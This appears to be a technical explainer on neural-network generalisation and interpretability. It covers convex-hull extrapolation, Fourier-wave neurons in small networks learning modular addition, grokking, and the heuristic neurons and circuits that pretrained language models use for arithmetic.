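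In the associator, the size of an example's term shows what would happen without that example, since leaving out B would remove exactly 0.25B from the output. This does not hold for gradient descent, because each example's contribution depends on how much of the error the others have already removed. Suppose a network with one weight, starting at zero, trains on two identical copies of an example with input 1 and target 1. Each copy contributes 0.5 to the final output of 1. If one copy is missing, training continues until the other has contributed the full 1, and the output is unchanged. The sum therefore records how training produced an output, whereas influence functions try to estimate what removing an example would do.

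The theorems imply a limit on what a network can learn. If the gradient at a new input is orthogonal to the gradient at every training example throughout training, every term in the sum is zero and training doesn't change the output for that input. Guo and colleagues built a partial case of this by training six ReLU neurons to fit the line y = 2x + 1 on inputs between 0 and 1.98. One neuron was active only for inputs above 2, so it received no training. It still affected the output there, and the network's test error stayed higher than when all six neurons had been active during training.

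Courtois and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Their networks solved simple tasks perfectly, but on the harder task of recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on shapes too different from those in training.

### The convex hull

A network might blend its examples in a stricter sense if a new input is a weighted average of training inputs, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training set. For the numbers 2 and 10, the hull is everything from 2 to 10. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting inside the hull is called interpolation, and predicting outside it is called extrapolation.

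Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem that if points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball and d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

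Real images behave similarly. When Balestriero and colleagues compared small patches of test images with the same patches of training images, the share of test patches inside the hull fell exponentially as the patches grew, and was negligible well before they reached the size of a full image. The researchers then repeated the test on 10, 20 or 30 activations chosen at random from the 512 that ResNet-18, a trained image network, computes for each image. The table gives the average percentage of test images inside the hull.

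| Images | Training images | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

So when image classifiers do well on test images, it can't be because those images are averages of training images. This is compatible with Domingos's theorem, which allows the weights to be negative and to add up to any total. The input (4, 7) in the earlier example lies well outside the convex hull of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and it needed weights of 5.5 and −1.5.

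However, being outside the hull is a poor measure of how new an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional test inputs fall outside the hull even when they come from the same source as the training data, because most of a high-dimensional shape's volume is near its boundary. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull test "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than training examples, because almost every new point then falls outside. Balestriero and colleagues themselves concluded that an input's position relative to the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise.

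A test image's distance from the hull of the training images may be more informative than whether it lies outside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images lie outside it, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

The result also depends on how the inputs are encoded, even when the sums to be learned are the same. If each pair in the modular addition task is a point on a 113-by-113 grid, the hull of a random 30% of the pairs covers nearly the whole grid, so almost every held-out pair is inside it. The addition network in effect receives each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. No list of zeros and ones is an average of other such lists, so in this encoding every held-out pair is outside the hull.

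## Small networks that learn modular addition, neuron by neuron

Researchers cannot use the theorems so far to distinguish a network that has memorised its examples from one that has learned a rule, so they have to examine the parts of trained networks. They have made the most progress with modular addition. Adding modulo p means adding on a clock with p hours, so 15 + 12 is 4 modulo 23.

Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network can solve modular addition using sine and cosine waves. They did not fully explain how neurons that are each nearly always wrong add up to the right answer. A later paper by He and colleagues explained this for a simpler network, in which one formula gives each neuron's contribution.

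### One wave per neuron

The network has a single layer of 512 neurons and adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. Given x and y, the neuron adds its input weights for x and for y, applies ReLU to the total, and multiplies its output weights by the result.

In their main runs, He and colleagues trained the network on all 529 pairs, so these runs don't test how it handles new inputs. The runs do show what kind of components the network learns when a lookup table would fit the data just as well.

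After training, the weights of every neuron followed two waves:

input weight for x = α·cos(2πkx/23 + φ)

output weight for answer c = β·cos(2πkc/23 + ψ)

The frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and 23. The phases φ and ψ shift the waves sideways, and α and β are their heights. These waves are called Fourier features. Each neuron had one dominant frequency, the same for input and output, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. The output phase was always twice the input phase. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly, and the heights were so similar that no neuron dominated.

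A neuron with such weights is active for about half of all pairs, so none of the 512 neurons stores an example in the sense of responding to only one training input.

The frequency of a neuron depends on its random starting weights, which contain a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues analysed how this mixture changes early in training, when the weights are still small, using squared activations in place of ReLU. For each frequency in a neuron, the two heights grow at these rates:

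α grows at 2p·αβ·cos(2φ − ψ)

β grows at p·α²·cos(2φ − ψ)

A frequency grows faster if it starts stronger or if its output phase is close to twice its input phase. Growth also brings the phases closer to that relation, so a small lead widens until one frequency has overtaken the rest. All neurons receive the same 529 examples, so the examples cannot explain why one neuron ends up with frequency 3 and another with frequency 8.

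With ReLU, small amounts of other frequencies also appear, such as three or five times the main one. The task alone does not guarantee this pattern. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

Similar waves appear in other networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single frequencies and matching phases in a network that adds on a 3-hour clock and a 5-hour clock at once. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a neuron, in a model trained on a compound arithmetic task, whose inputs match the predicted wave of frequency 11 almost perfectly.

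### The contribution of one neuron

The algebra is easier with squares than with ReLU, so suppose that each neuron squares its total. Write ω for 2πk/p, set the output phase to 2φ, and leave out the heights, which only multiply everything by α²β. The activation is then:

[cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ)]²

Three steps of school trigonometry turn this into a readable formula:

1. The sum of the two cosines equals 2·cos(ω(x − y)/2)·cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).
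2. Squaring this gives an activation of 2·cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·[1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)].
3. The neuron multiplies this by its output weight for answer c, which is cos(ωc + 2φ). A product of two cosines is half the sum of two others, so the contribution to c is:

cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·[cos(ω(x + y − c)) + 2·cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the signal. It is largest when c is the right answer, whatever the neuron's phase. The other two terms are noise, because where they peak depends on the phase.

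Step 2 also shows why the doubled phase is useful. For a given difference x − y, the activation depends on the sum x + y through the wave cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ), and the output weights follow the same wave. The neuron is therefore most active when its largest output weight is on the right answer.

### Nine neurons that add modulo 7

A network that adds modulo p = 7 with nine neurons is small enough to check by hand. It has one neuron for each combination of frequency (1, 2 or 3) and phase (0, π/3 or 2π/3). One example input is 2 + 3, for which the right answer is 5.

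For the neuron with frequency 1 and phase 0, the three terms in the brackets add up to 1.56 for answer 0 (−0.22 + 2 − 0.22) and to −0.35 for answer 5 (1 − 0.45 − 0.90). The factor in front of the brackets is 0.81 for every answer, so it doesn't change how the answers rank. This neuron therefore pushes the network towards 0 and away from 5.

Its activation is never negative, like those of the ReLU neurons described earlier, so it ranks 0 first for every other input too. It is right on 7 of the 49 possible pairs, those whose sum is 0. The table gives the contributions of all nine neurons for 2 + 3, now with the factor included.

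| Frequency | Phase | Activation | Answer ranked first | Score for 0 | Score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 | −0.28 |
| 1 | π/3 | 3.17 | 5 | −1.59 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 2π/3 | 0.43 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| 2 | π/3 | 0.84 | 6 | −0.42 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2π/3 | 1.42 | 1 | −0.71 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | π/3 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
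| 3 | 2π/3 | 0.14 | 3 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| All nine | | | | −1.50 | 3.75 |

The other totals are 1.125 for the answers 4 and 6 and −1.5 for 1, 2 and 3. Dividing the totals by 1.5 gives scores of 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for its two neighbours and −1 for the rest, so the combined output is right by a clear margin.

He and colleagues describe this as majority voting, but the network gets the right answer by adding up the neurons' scores. Voting in the jury theorem counts only first choices. Three neurons rank 0 first and only one ranks 5 first, so counting first choices would give the wrong answer, 0.

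The neuron in the table with frequency 1 and phase π/3 responds to a broad range of sums around 5. For 2 + 3, it ranks 5 first and supplies 3.03 of the 3.75 points, and without it the network answers 1. This might seem to contradict the claim that no part is right, and someone who ablated neurons on this input alone could easily conclude that the neuron stores the fact that 2 + 3 = 5. But it is even more active for 6 + 6 (3.91) and 2 + 2 (3.65), and it also ranks 5 first for 2 + 2, where the right answer is 4. Like each of the other eight neurons, it is right on 7 of the 49 pairs.

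### How the noise cancels

The three neurons that share a frequency have doubled phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, which are equally spaced around a circle. Three waves shifted by these amounts add to zero everywhere, so the first noise term vanishes. The second noise term contains 4φ, which gives 0°, 240° and 480°. Since 480° is equivalent to 120°, these are the same three angles, and this term vanishes too.

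In general, the noise cancels if, over the neurons that share a frequency,

Σ exp(2iφ) = 0 and Σ exp(4iφ) = 0

where exp(iθ) stands for the point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1. Three is the smallest number of phases that can meet both conditions. If all nine neurons had phase 0 instead, each would rank 0 first, and the network would answer 0 to every question.

Once the noise is gone, N neurons of one frequency together contribute

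N·cos²(ω(x − y)/2)·cos(ω(x + y − c))

to answer c. This is highest at the right answer for every input, so the three neurons of any one frequency already add correctly as a group, just as the idealised groups of Nanda and colleagues do. The trouble is the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2), which can be tiny. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.92 for 2 + 3 but by only 0.06 when the two numbers differ by 3. Each frequency is weak for different pairs, so the frequencies cover for one another. With all three, the lead is at least 2.6 for every pair.

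To add up the frequencies, rewrite the squared cosine as before. The contribution of one frequency becomes:

(N/2)·cos(ω(x + y − c)) + (N/4)·[cos(ω(2x − c)) + cos(ω(2y − c))]

For any whole number z, the sum of cos(2πkz/p) over the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, and −1/2 otherwise. The waves thus reinforce one another at a single point and nearly cancel everywhere else. The total score for answer c is therefore

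(N/2)·[−1 + (p/2)·1(c = x + y) + (p/4)·1(c = 2x) + (p/4)·1(c = 2y)]

where 1(…) is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 7 and N = 3, this gives the totals above. The runners-up for 2 + 3 were 4 and 6 because they are twice 2 and twice 3. When x and y are equal, all three peaks fall on the right answer and the lead is larger still.

This formula covers every input, so it proves that the idealised network is right on all pairs. The network's confidence depends on the heights of the waves. In the nine-neuron example, the right answer gets a probability of 86%, and doubling every contribution would raise that to 99%.

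Trained networks meet the conditions only approximately. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues restricted the frequencies or the phases in networks of 128 neurons, all with waves of the same height. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all eleven. When a network had every frequency it needed but its phases were squeezed into a fifth of the circle, the noise didn't cancel and the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing evenly among 23 answers.

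### From squares to ReLU

The derivation assumes squared activations, but the network was trained with ReLU. He and colleagues checked whether this matters by replacing ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. The network still got every pair right with squares, fourth powers and absolute values. With x and x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing.

The even spread of the phases explains this. If two neurons have phases φ and φ + 180°, their input weights are opposite and their output weights are the same. Their contributions therefore cancel if the function they apply changes sign with its input, and add up if its output is the same for x and −x. ReLU is half of x plus half of the absolute value of x, so across the network the x terms cancel and the absolute value terms remain, which behave much like a square.

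*Probability-Signature Dynamics* contains a proof for ReLU itself. The proof sets the weights by hand, with separate random phases for the two numbers and an output phase equal to their sum. The expected contribution of a neuron with frequency k to answer c is then:

(4/(3π²))·cos(2πk(x + y − c)/p)

The right answer therefore has the highest expected score, about 0.135 per neuron. As the number of neurons grows, the random fluctuations average out, and the probability that the network is right on a given pair approaches 1.

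However, the proof's formula requires about 200,000 neurons modulo 7, and about 17 billion modulo 113, to guarantee a 99% chance of adding a given pair correctly. The networks in the same study did well modulo 113 with 2,000. So the proof shows that ReLU waves can add correctly, but it doesn't explain why a network of realistic size succeeds. Trained networks presumably spread their phases more evenly than chance would, or need less cancellation than the proof assumes.

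### From memorising to generalising

A network's components are relevant to the question of new inputs only once the network is right on pairs it never trained on. In modular addition, a network often fits its training pairs, stays wrong on the others for a long time, and then improves quite suddenly. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed success, called grokking, in 2022.

He and colleagues produced grokking modulo 23 by training on a random 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step. The run had three stages:

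1. In the first 2,200 steps or so, the network memorised. It began with the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, and for a while it got all the other training pairs wrong. By the end of the stage it was right on every training pair and on about 70% of the held-out pairs.
2. Until about step 10,000, the main frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others. The loss on held-out pairs dropped sharply.
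3. After that, weight decay did nearly all the work. The weights shrank, and accuracy on held-out pairs crept up to 100%.

The 70% at the end of the first stage consists of the mirrored pairs, which are not new inputs for this network. So only about 37 of the roughly 132 held-out pairs in this run test new sums.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, ran a larger test with addition modulo 31. They held out 40% of the 961 pairs and gave the network separate codes for the first and second number, so a pair and its mirror image were different inputs. About 160 of the held-out pairs had no mirror image in training. With a standard training method, accuracy on all held-out pairs reached 99.8%, so the network must have been right on practically all of those 160.

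The components can be ready before the combined output is. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks, each with 512 ReLU neurons, to add modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to over 90%.

During this period they repeatedly fitted new output weights to the neurons, using only the training pairs and leaving the network itself unchanged. The new weights passed 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own weights did. Over those steps, the neurons already carried enough information to add held-out pairs, but the network's own output weights turned their activity into wrong answers.

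Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also measured how much of the variation in the neurons' activity depended only on the sum of the two numbers. That share rose from about 2% to 12%, so most of the variation was still unrelated to the sum when the networks had become accurate. Even in theory, when a neuron squares the sum of two equal waves, only 40% of the variation in the result follows x + y, because the result also contains waves in x − y, 2x and 2y. Those other waves have to cancel when the neurons' outputs are combined.

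Each of the 20 runs used its own random set of training pairs, and all of them generalised. Success therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of examples, but the runs don't show what any single example contributes.

Weight decay can decide whether a network generalises at all. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, networks trained on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Four levels of weight decay gave four outcomes:

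| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All fitted | All fitted | All wrong |
| 0.0001 | Nearly all fitted | Nearly all fitted | Nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | Fitted | Forgotten | Right |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

The network in the second row is hard to explain with any simple account. It added new pairs correctly but also reproduced roughly a thousand arbitrary labels that no rule could supply, so it must have stored particular examples somewhere. It is unlikely to have stored them in the neurons with the cleanest waves, because those neurons' growth came mainly from the correctly labelled pairs.

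Memorised examples may not be stored in single neurons either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* works through the simplest case, a ReLU network with one training example. Each update raises the output weight for the example's label in every neuron the example activates, in proportion to that neuron's activation. The network therefore stores the example as many small weight changes spread over a random subset of its neurons. A search for neurons that each respond to only one input would find none, even though the network has memorised the example.

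### How the training method changes the parts

Two networks can learn the same rule but divide the work among their parts differently. They can even use different algorithms, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza*. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds angles, like those on a clock face. In the "pizza" algorithm, the score for each possible answer also depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. Changing the architecture, the settings or the random starting weights can change which algorithm a network learns.

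Sager and colleagues varied the learning rule, which is how training computes a correction for each neuron and turns it into weight changes. Every rule that led to generalisation produced the clock-like computation. In all these networks, a measure of how little the score depends on the distance between the numbers was above 0.97. Zhong and colleagues had reported values of 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network.

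However, the networks differed in how many of the 15 possible frequencies modulo 31 they used. Sager and colleagues kept only the strongest frequencies in the input weights and counted how many each network needed to retain 95% of its accuracy on held-out pairs. Networks trained with backpropagation and Adam, the usual combination, needed 6.7 on average. Those trained with deep feedback control, in which a controller steers the network towards the right output and each layer learns from the adjustment, needed 9.3.

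The number of neurons involved differed even more. Sager and colleagues estimated it from the output weights, so the estimate is low when only a few neurons have large weights. With the standard method, the network effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, and 84 were almost idle. When they rescaled the corrections so that every neuron received a correction of the same size, the network effectively used about 254. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was slightly lower, at 97.6%.

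These differences affect what an ablation study would find. When Sager and colleagues repeatedly deleted the neuron whose removal did the most damage, the standard network fell below 50% accuracy after losing 23 neurons, and the more evenly trained one after losing 61. When they instead deleted the neurons with the smallest output weights first, the standard network stayed above 90% accuracy until it had lost 62% of its neurons, and the other only until it had lost 20%. The importance of a single component therefore depends partly on the training method, and the number of important neurons in one network is weak evidence of how many the task requires.

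Some learning rules never produced waves that generalise. For example, a network trained with feedback alignment, which sends corrections back through fixed random weights, fitted its training pairs but was still wrong on nearly all the others after 15,000 passes.

### The limits of a toy task

Even for these networks, the formulas give an incomplete explanation. Sager and colleagues fitted the ideal waves to the scores of their trained networks. The fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair, but they accounted for only 57% of the variation in the scores of the standard network and 42% in the evenly trained one. The remainder differed considerably between runs, so it is probably not a second algorithm that all the networks share. About half of what the components contribute is therefore unexplained, although it is harmless.

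The waves also depend a lot on the task. Modular addition goes round in a circle, and waves are the natural way to describe a circle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* predicts that networks trained on XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, will develop weights that switch between two values instead of rising and falling smoothly, and the trained networks did. Most of what a language model learns has no such tidy structure from which to predict the shape of its components.

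Components that suit one operation can be useless for another. In experiments by Sager and colleagues, a standard network that had already learned addition learned subtraction in 640 passes, compared with 1,410 for a network starting from scratch. But the network trained on addition took 1,800 passes to learn multiplication, compared with 1,200 from scratch.

A single rule also determines every answer in modular addition, so a network can get them all right without storing anything about particular examples. Nobody can work out a country's capital from the capitals of other countries, so a network that names capitals must have stored them. The experiment with random labels is the closest these small networks come to that situation, and it doesn't show which components store the labels.

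Researchers can check each neuron here against all 529 possible inputs. For a language model, they can only test a sample of inputs, so they could easily miss a neuron that responds to a single training sentence.

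## Arithmetic in pretrained language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a large body of text. Nobody gives it a table of sums to learn, but it picks up some arithmetic from this training. Many models treat a whole number such as 226 as one token, so a problem like "226 − 68 =" takes four tokens and its answer takes one. With numbers from 0 to 300, there are about 90,000 pairs for each operation. Researchers can record a neuron's activation on all of them, so they could find a neuron that responded to just one problem.

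In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models in this way. They used the pretrained models without any further training. The table gives the share of problems each model got right.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
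| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Division here keeps only the whole-number part of the answer, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Half of the division problems have the answer 0, which explains why the two weakest models do so well on them. The main analysis concerns Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights in 32 layers.

### Finding the circuit

To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's output with its output from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the component matters, the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. They repeated this with 100 problems per operation, all of which the model normally answered correctly.

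Only a few attention heads had much effect. One copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the second number, and a third copies the operator. Before this copying, the first layer of neurons adds some information about each number separately. For instance, one of its neurons is active for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers above 100. After the copying, the layers of neurons in the second half of the network process the combined information at the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the activations there, but not from those at any earlier position.

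To test whether this circuit is enough, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit, and rescaled the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96 on average, which measures how close the right answer's logit came to the highest one, not the share of problems the circuit got right. The ratio is 1 only when the right answer has the highest logit, so a score below 1 means that the circuit ranked a wrong answer first on some problems, perhaps by a small margin.

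Most of the neurons in the later layers were also unnecessary. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness, as this score is called. On average, two operations share only about half of the neurons that either uses.

### From 226 − 68 to 158

As in the addition network, each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total. One can estimate from that list which answers the neuron promotes directly. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. About 4,200 subtractions of numbers from 0 to 300 have such a result. The neuron therefore raises the logit of 158 for 226 − 68, but it does little to distinguish 158 from 157 or 163.

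Other neurons respond to other patterns in this problem, such as an even first number, and each adds a little to the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons "heuristic neurons" and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

Rules this vague can together single out one number. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer ending in 8, and a third to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three points.

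| Answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all three points, although each neuron gives equal support to many wrong answers.

The real neurons fall into five types:

- Range neurons respond when a number or the result lies in some interval, like the neuron for 150 to 180.
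- Modulo neurons respond to remainders. One subtraction neuron fires when the result is a multiple of 8, and the numbers it promotes most are 192, 384 and 288.
- Pattern neurons respond to digits, such as a 6 in the tens place of a sum.
- Identical-operand neurons respond when the two numbers are equal.
- Multi-result neurons, which occur only in division, promote a small set of unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

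Some of these neurons don't promote answers directly. A neuron that responds only to the first number usually passes information to later layers instead.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a neuron followed a rule by comparing the problems that fit the rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, they instead chose the problems on which the neuron most promoted the right answer. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as following the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule.

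Broad rules can pass this test easily. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that responds equally to odd and even first numbers would already overlap with that rule by about 50%, and one that responds somewhat more to even ones would pass 60%. The rules also came from inspecting the neurons for patterns a person could recognise. So the 91% shows that most of these neurons respond to something simple, but not that the rules describe them completely.

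### Switching the heuristics off

If the model relies on these rules, removing the neurons for one rule should reduce accuracy most on the problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for one rule at a time, using 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fit, and usually fell less on the others.

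A drop of 29 points leaves about two thirds of the answers right. One reason is that many neurons do not activate on some of the problems that fit their rule. Another is that each answer draws on several rules, so the remaining ones still support it. Other components may also partly compensate for the loss.

Nikankin and colleagues therefore also switched off neurons for several rules at once. For each problem, they identified the rules that applied to its numbers and its right answer, and switched off the neurons that followed those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero.

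These experiments show that the neurons matter, and that one can predict which of them matter for a given problem. They are weaker evidence that the neurons form a "bag" rather than one coherent method. The selection uses the right answer, so it tends to pick neurons that raise that answer's logit. Removing those neurons would hurt performance even if they all belonged to a single method.

Nikankin and colleagues searched published copies of Pythia from many points in its training for an earlier method that the heuristics replaced, but found none. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, removing the neurons for the relevant rules already ruined the answers. The final set of neurons developed gradually, with no sign of the sudden improvement seen in small networks that learn modular addition.

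### Wrong answers

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B gets problems wrong because too few heuristics apply to them, by comparing 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong answers had more associated neurons on average, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong, because they were less active or gave that particular number a low score. The model errs when a wrong number scores higher than the right one, so an error could also come from strong support for the wrong number, which this comparison did not measure.

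### Whether these neurons match training examples

None of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues describe stores an example, since even the narrowest rules cover hundreds of problems. The researchers still call the rules memorised, and place the model's method somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. On their view, the model would have memorised a rule such as "results from 150 to 180", which covers thousands of problems, some of which may never have appeared in its training text.

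Some neurons are right by themselves, but only on families of problems that share one answer. One neuron in layer 30 responds to subtractions of a number from itself, such as 57 − 57, and promotes 0 more than any other number. There are 301 such problems, and the neuron's own contribution ranks the right answer first on every one for which it fires. Another neuron responds to divisions whose answer is 5, of which there are about 1,500, and promotes 5 most.

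A range neuron does much worse. One addition neuron responds to sums from about 240 to 270 and gives its highest score to 254. Of the 7,936 pairs with sums in that range, 255 add up to 254, so the neuron by itself would be right about 3% of the time if it fired for all of them.

As with the addition network, no one has tested whether the model's parts can be traced to training examples. Nikankin and colleagues also did not establish which problems occur in the training text. It may well include 226 − 68 = 158, so the model's correct answer to that problem is not evidence about how it handles new inputs.

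### Two paths to 36 + 59

Anthropic has examined how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons. They trained the features so that only a few were active at once, about 235 per token out of 30 million in the largest version. They then traced which features contributed to the answer and through which other features.

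The model uses two main routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, combining features for numbers near 30 and near 59 into a feature for sums of about 92. The other finds the last digit, combining features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 into a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither route is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

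The last-digit route contains what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for 6 and 9. The network needs an intermediate step like this because a feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers and fires if the total is high enough. Let u(x) be the contribution from the first number and v(y) the contribution from the second, with the threshold already subtracted, so that the feature fires when u(x) + v(y) is positive. Suppose it should fire whenever the sum is 5. Then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) must both be positive, so all four terms together are positive. Those terms can be regrouped as u(1) + v(3) and u(2) + v(4), at least one of which must also be positive. The feature therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is 4 or 6. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids the problem because it can require both contributions at once.

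The features only approximate the model's own neurons, with a reconstruction error of about 22% in the largest version. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the two routes by intervening in the model itself. They reversed the activity of groups of features, a stronger change than switching them off. When they reversed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit route collapsed, the rough-size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they reversed the rough-size features of the two numbers, the last-digit route was unaffected.

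Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into coincidences such as the last digit of 98 matching that of 9 + 9. If the model had reached 98 by adding 9 to 9, reversing the feature for 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but it answered 91.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 comes closer to storing an example than any of the neurons above. Large collections of text contain facts like "6 + 9 = 15" many times. But the feature also fires for 36 + 59 and about 98 other pairs of numbers below 100, so it stores the fact in a form the model can reuse. By itself, it promotes answers ending in 5 but doesn't determine which of them is right.

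Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers, where one represents sums ending in 95. On this problem, that feature is close to correct by itself. It can be right because earlier features, which were not right by themselves, have already narrowed down the answer. Whether a network contains a part that is right by itself therefore depends on how late in the computation one looks.

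### Adding by turning circles

A rival account holds that language models add by a single geometrical method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the activations for a number a follow nine simple functions:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

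Each cosine and sine together place the number on a circle that repeats every T steps, and a itself adds a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a spiral, or helix. To add two numbers, the model would turn each circle by the angles of both, as in the "clock" algorithm that small networks use for modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
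|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |

On the circle of period 100, neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circles with shorter periods separate those neighbours clearly, and position along the straight line distinguishes 95 from 195.

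To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced its activations for the first number with those for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new right answer rose. It rose by 8.34 at the most effective layer with the actual activations, by 7.21 with activations rebuilt from the helix, and by 6.13 with a standard statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result does not come merely from having nine functions to fit.

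Kantamneni and Tegmark then assigned stages of the method to parts of GPT-J. Attention heads in layers 9 to 14 carry the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With all but about 1% of the neurons held at their averages, the model got 80% of the prompts right. When they replaced the inputs of that 1% with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

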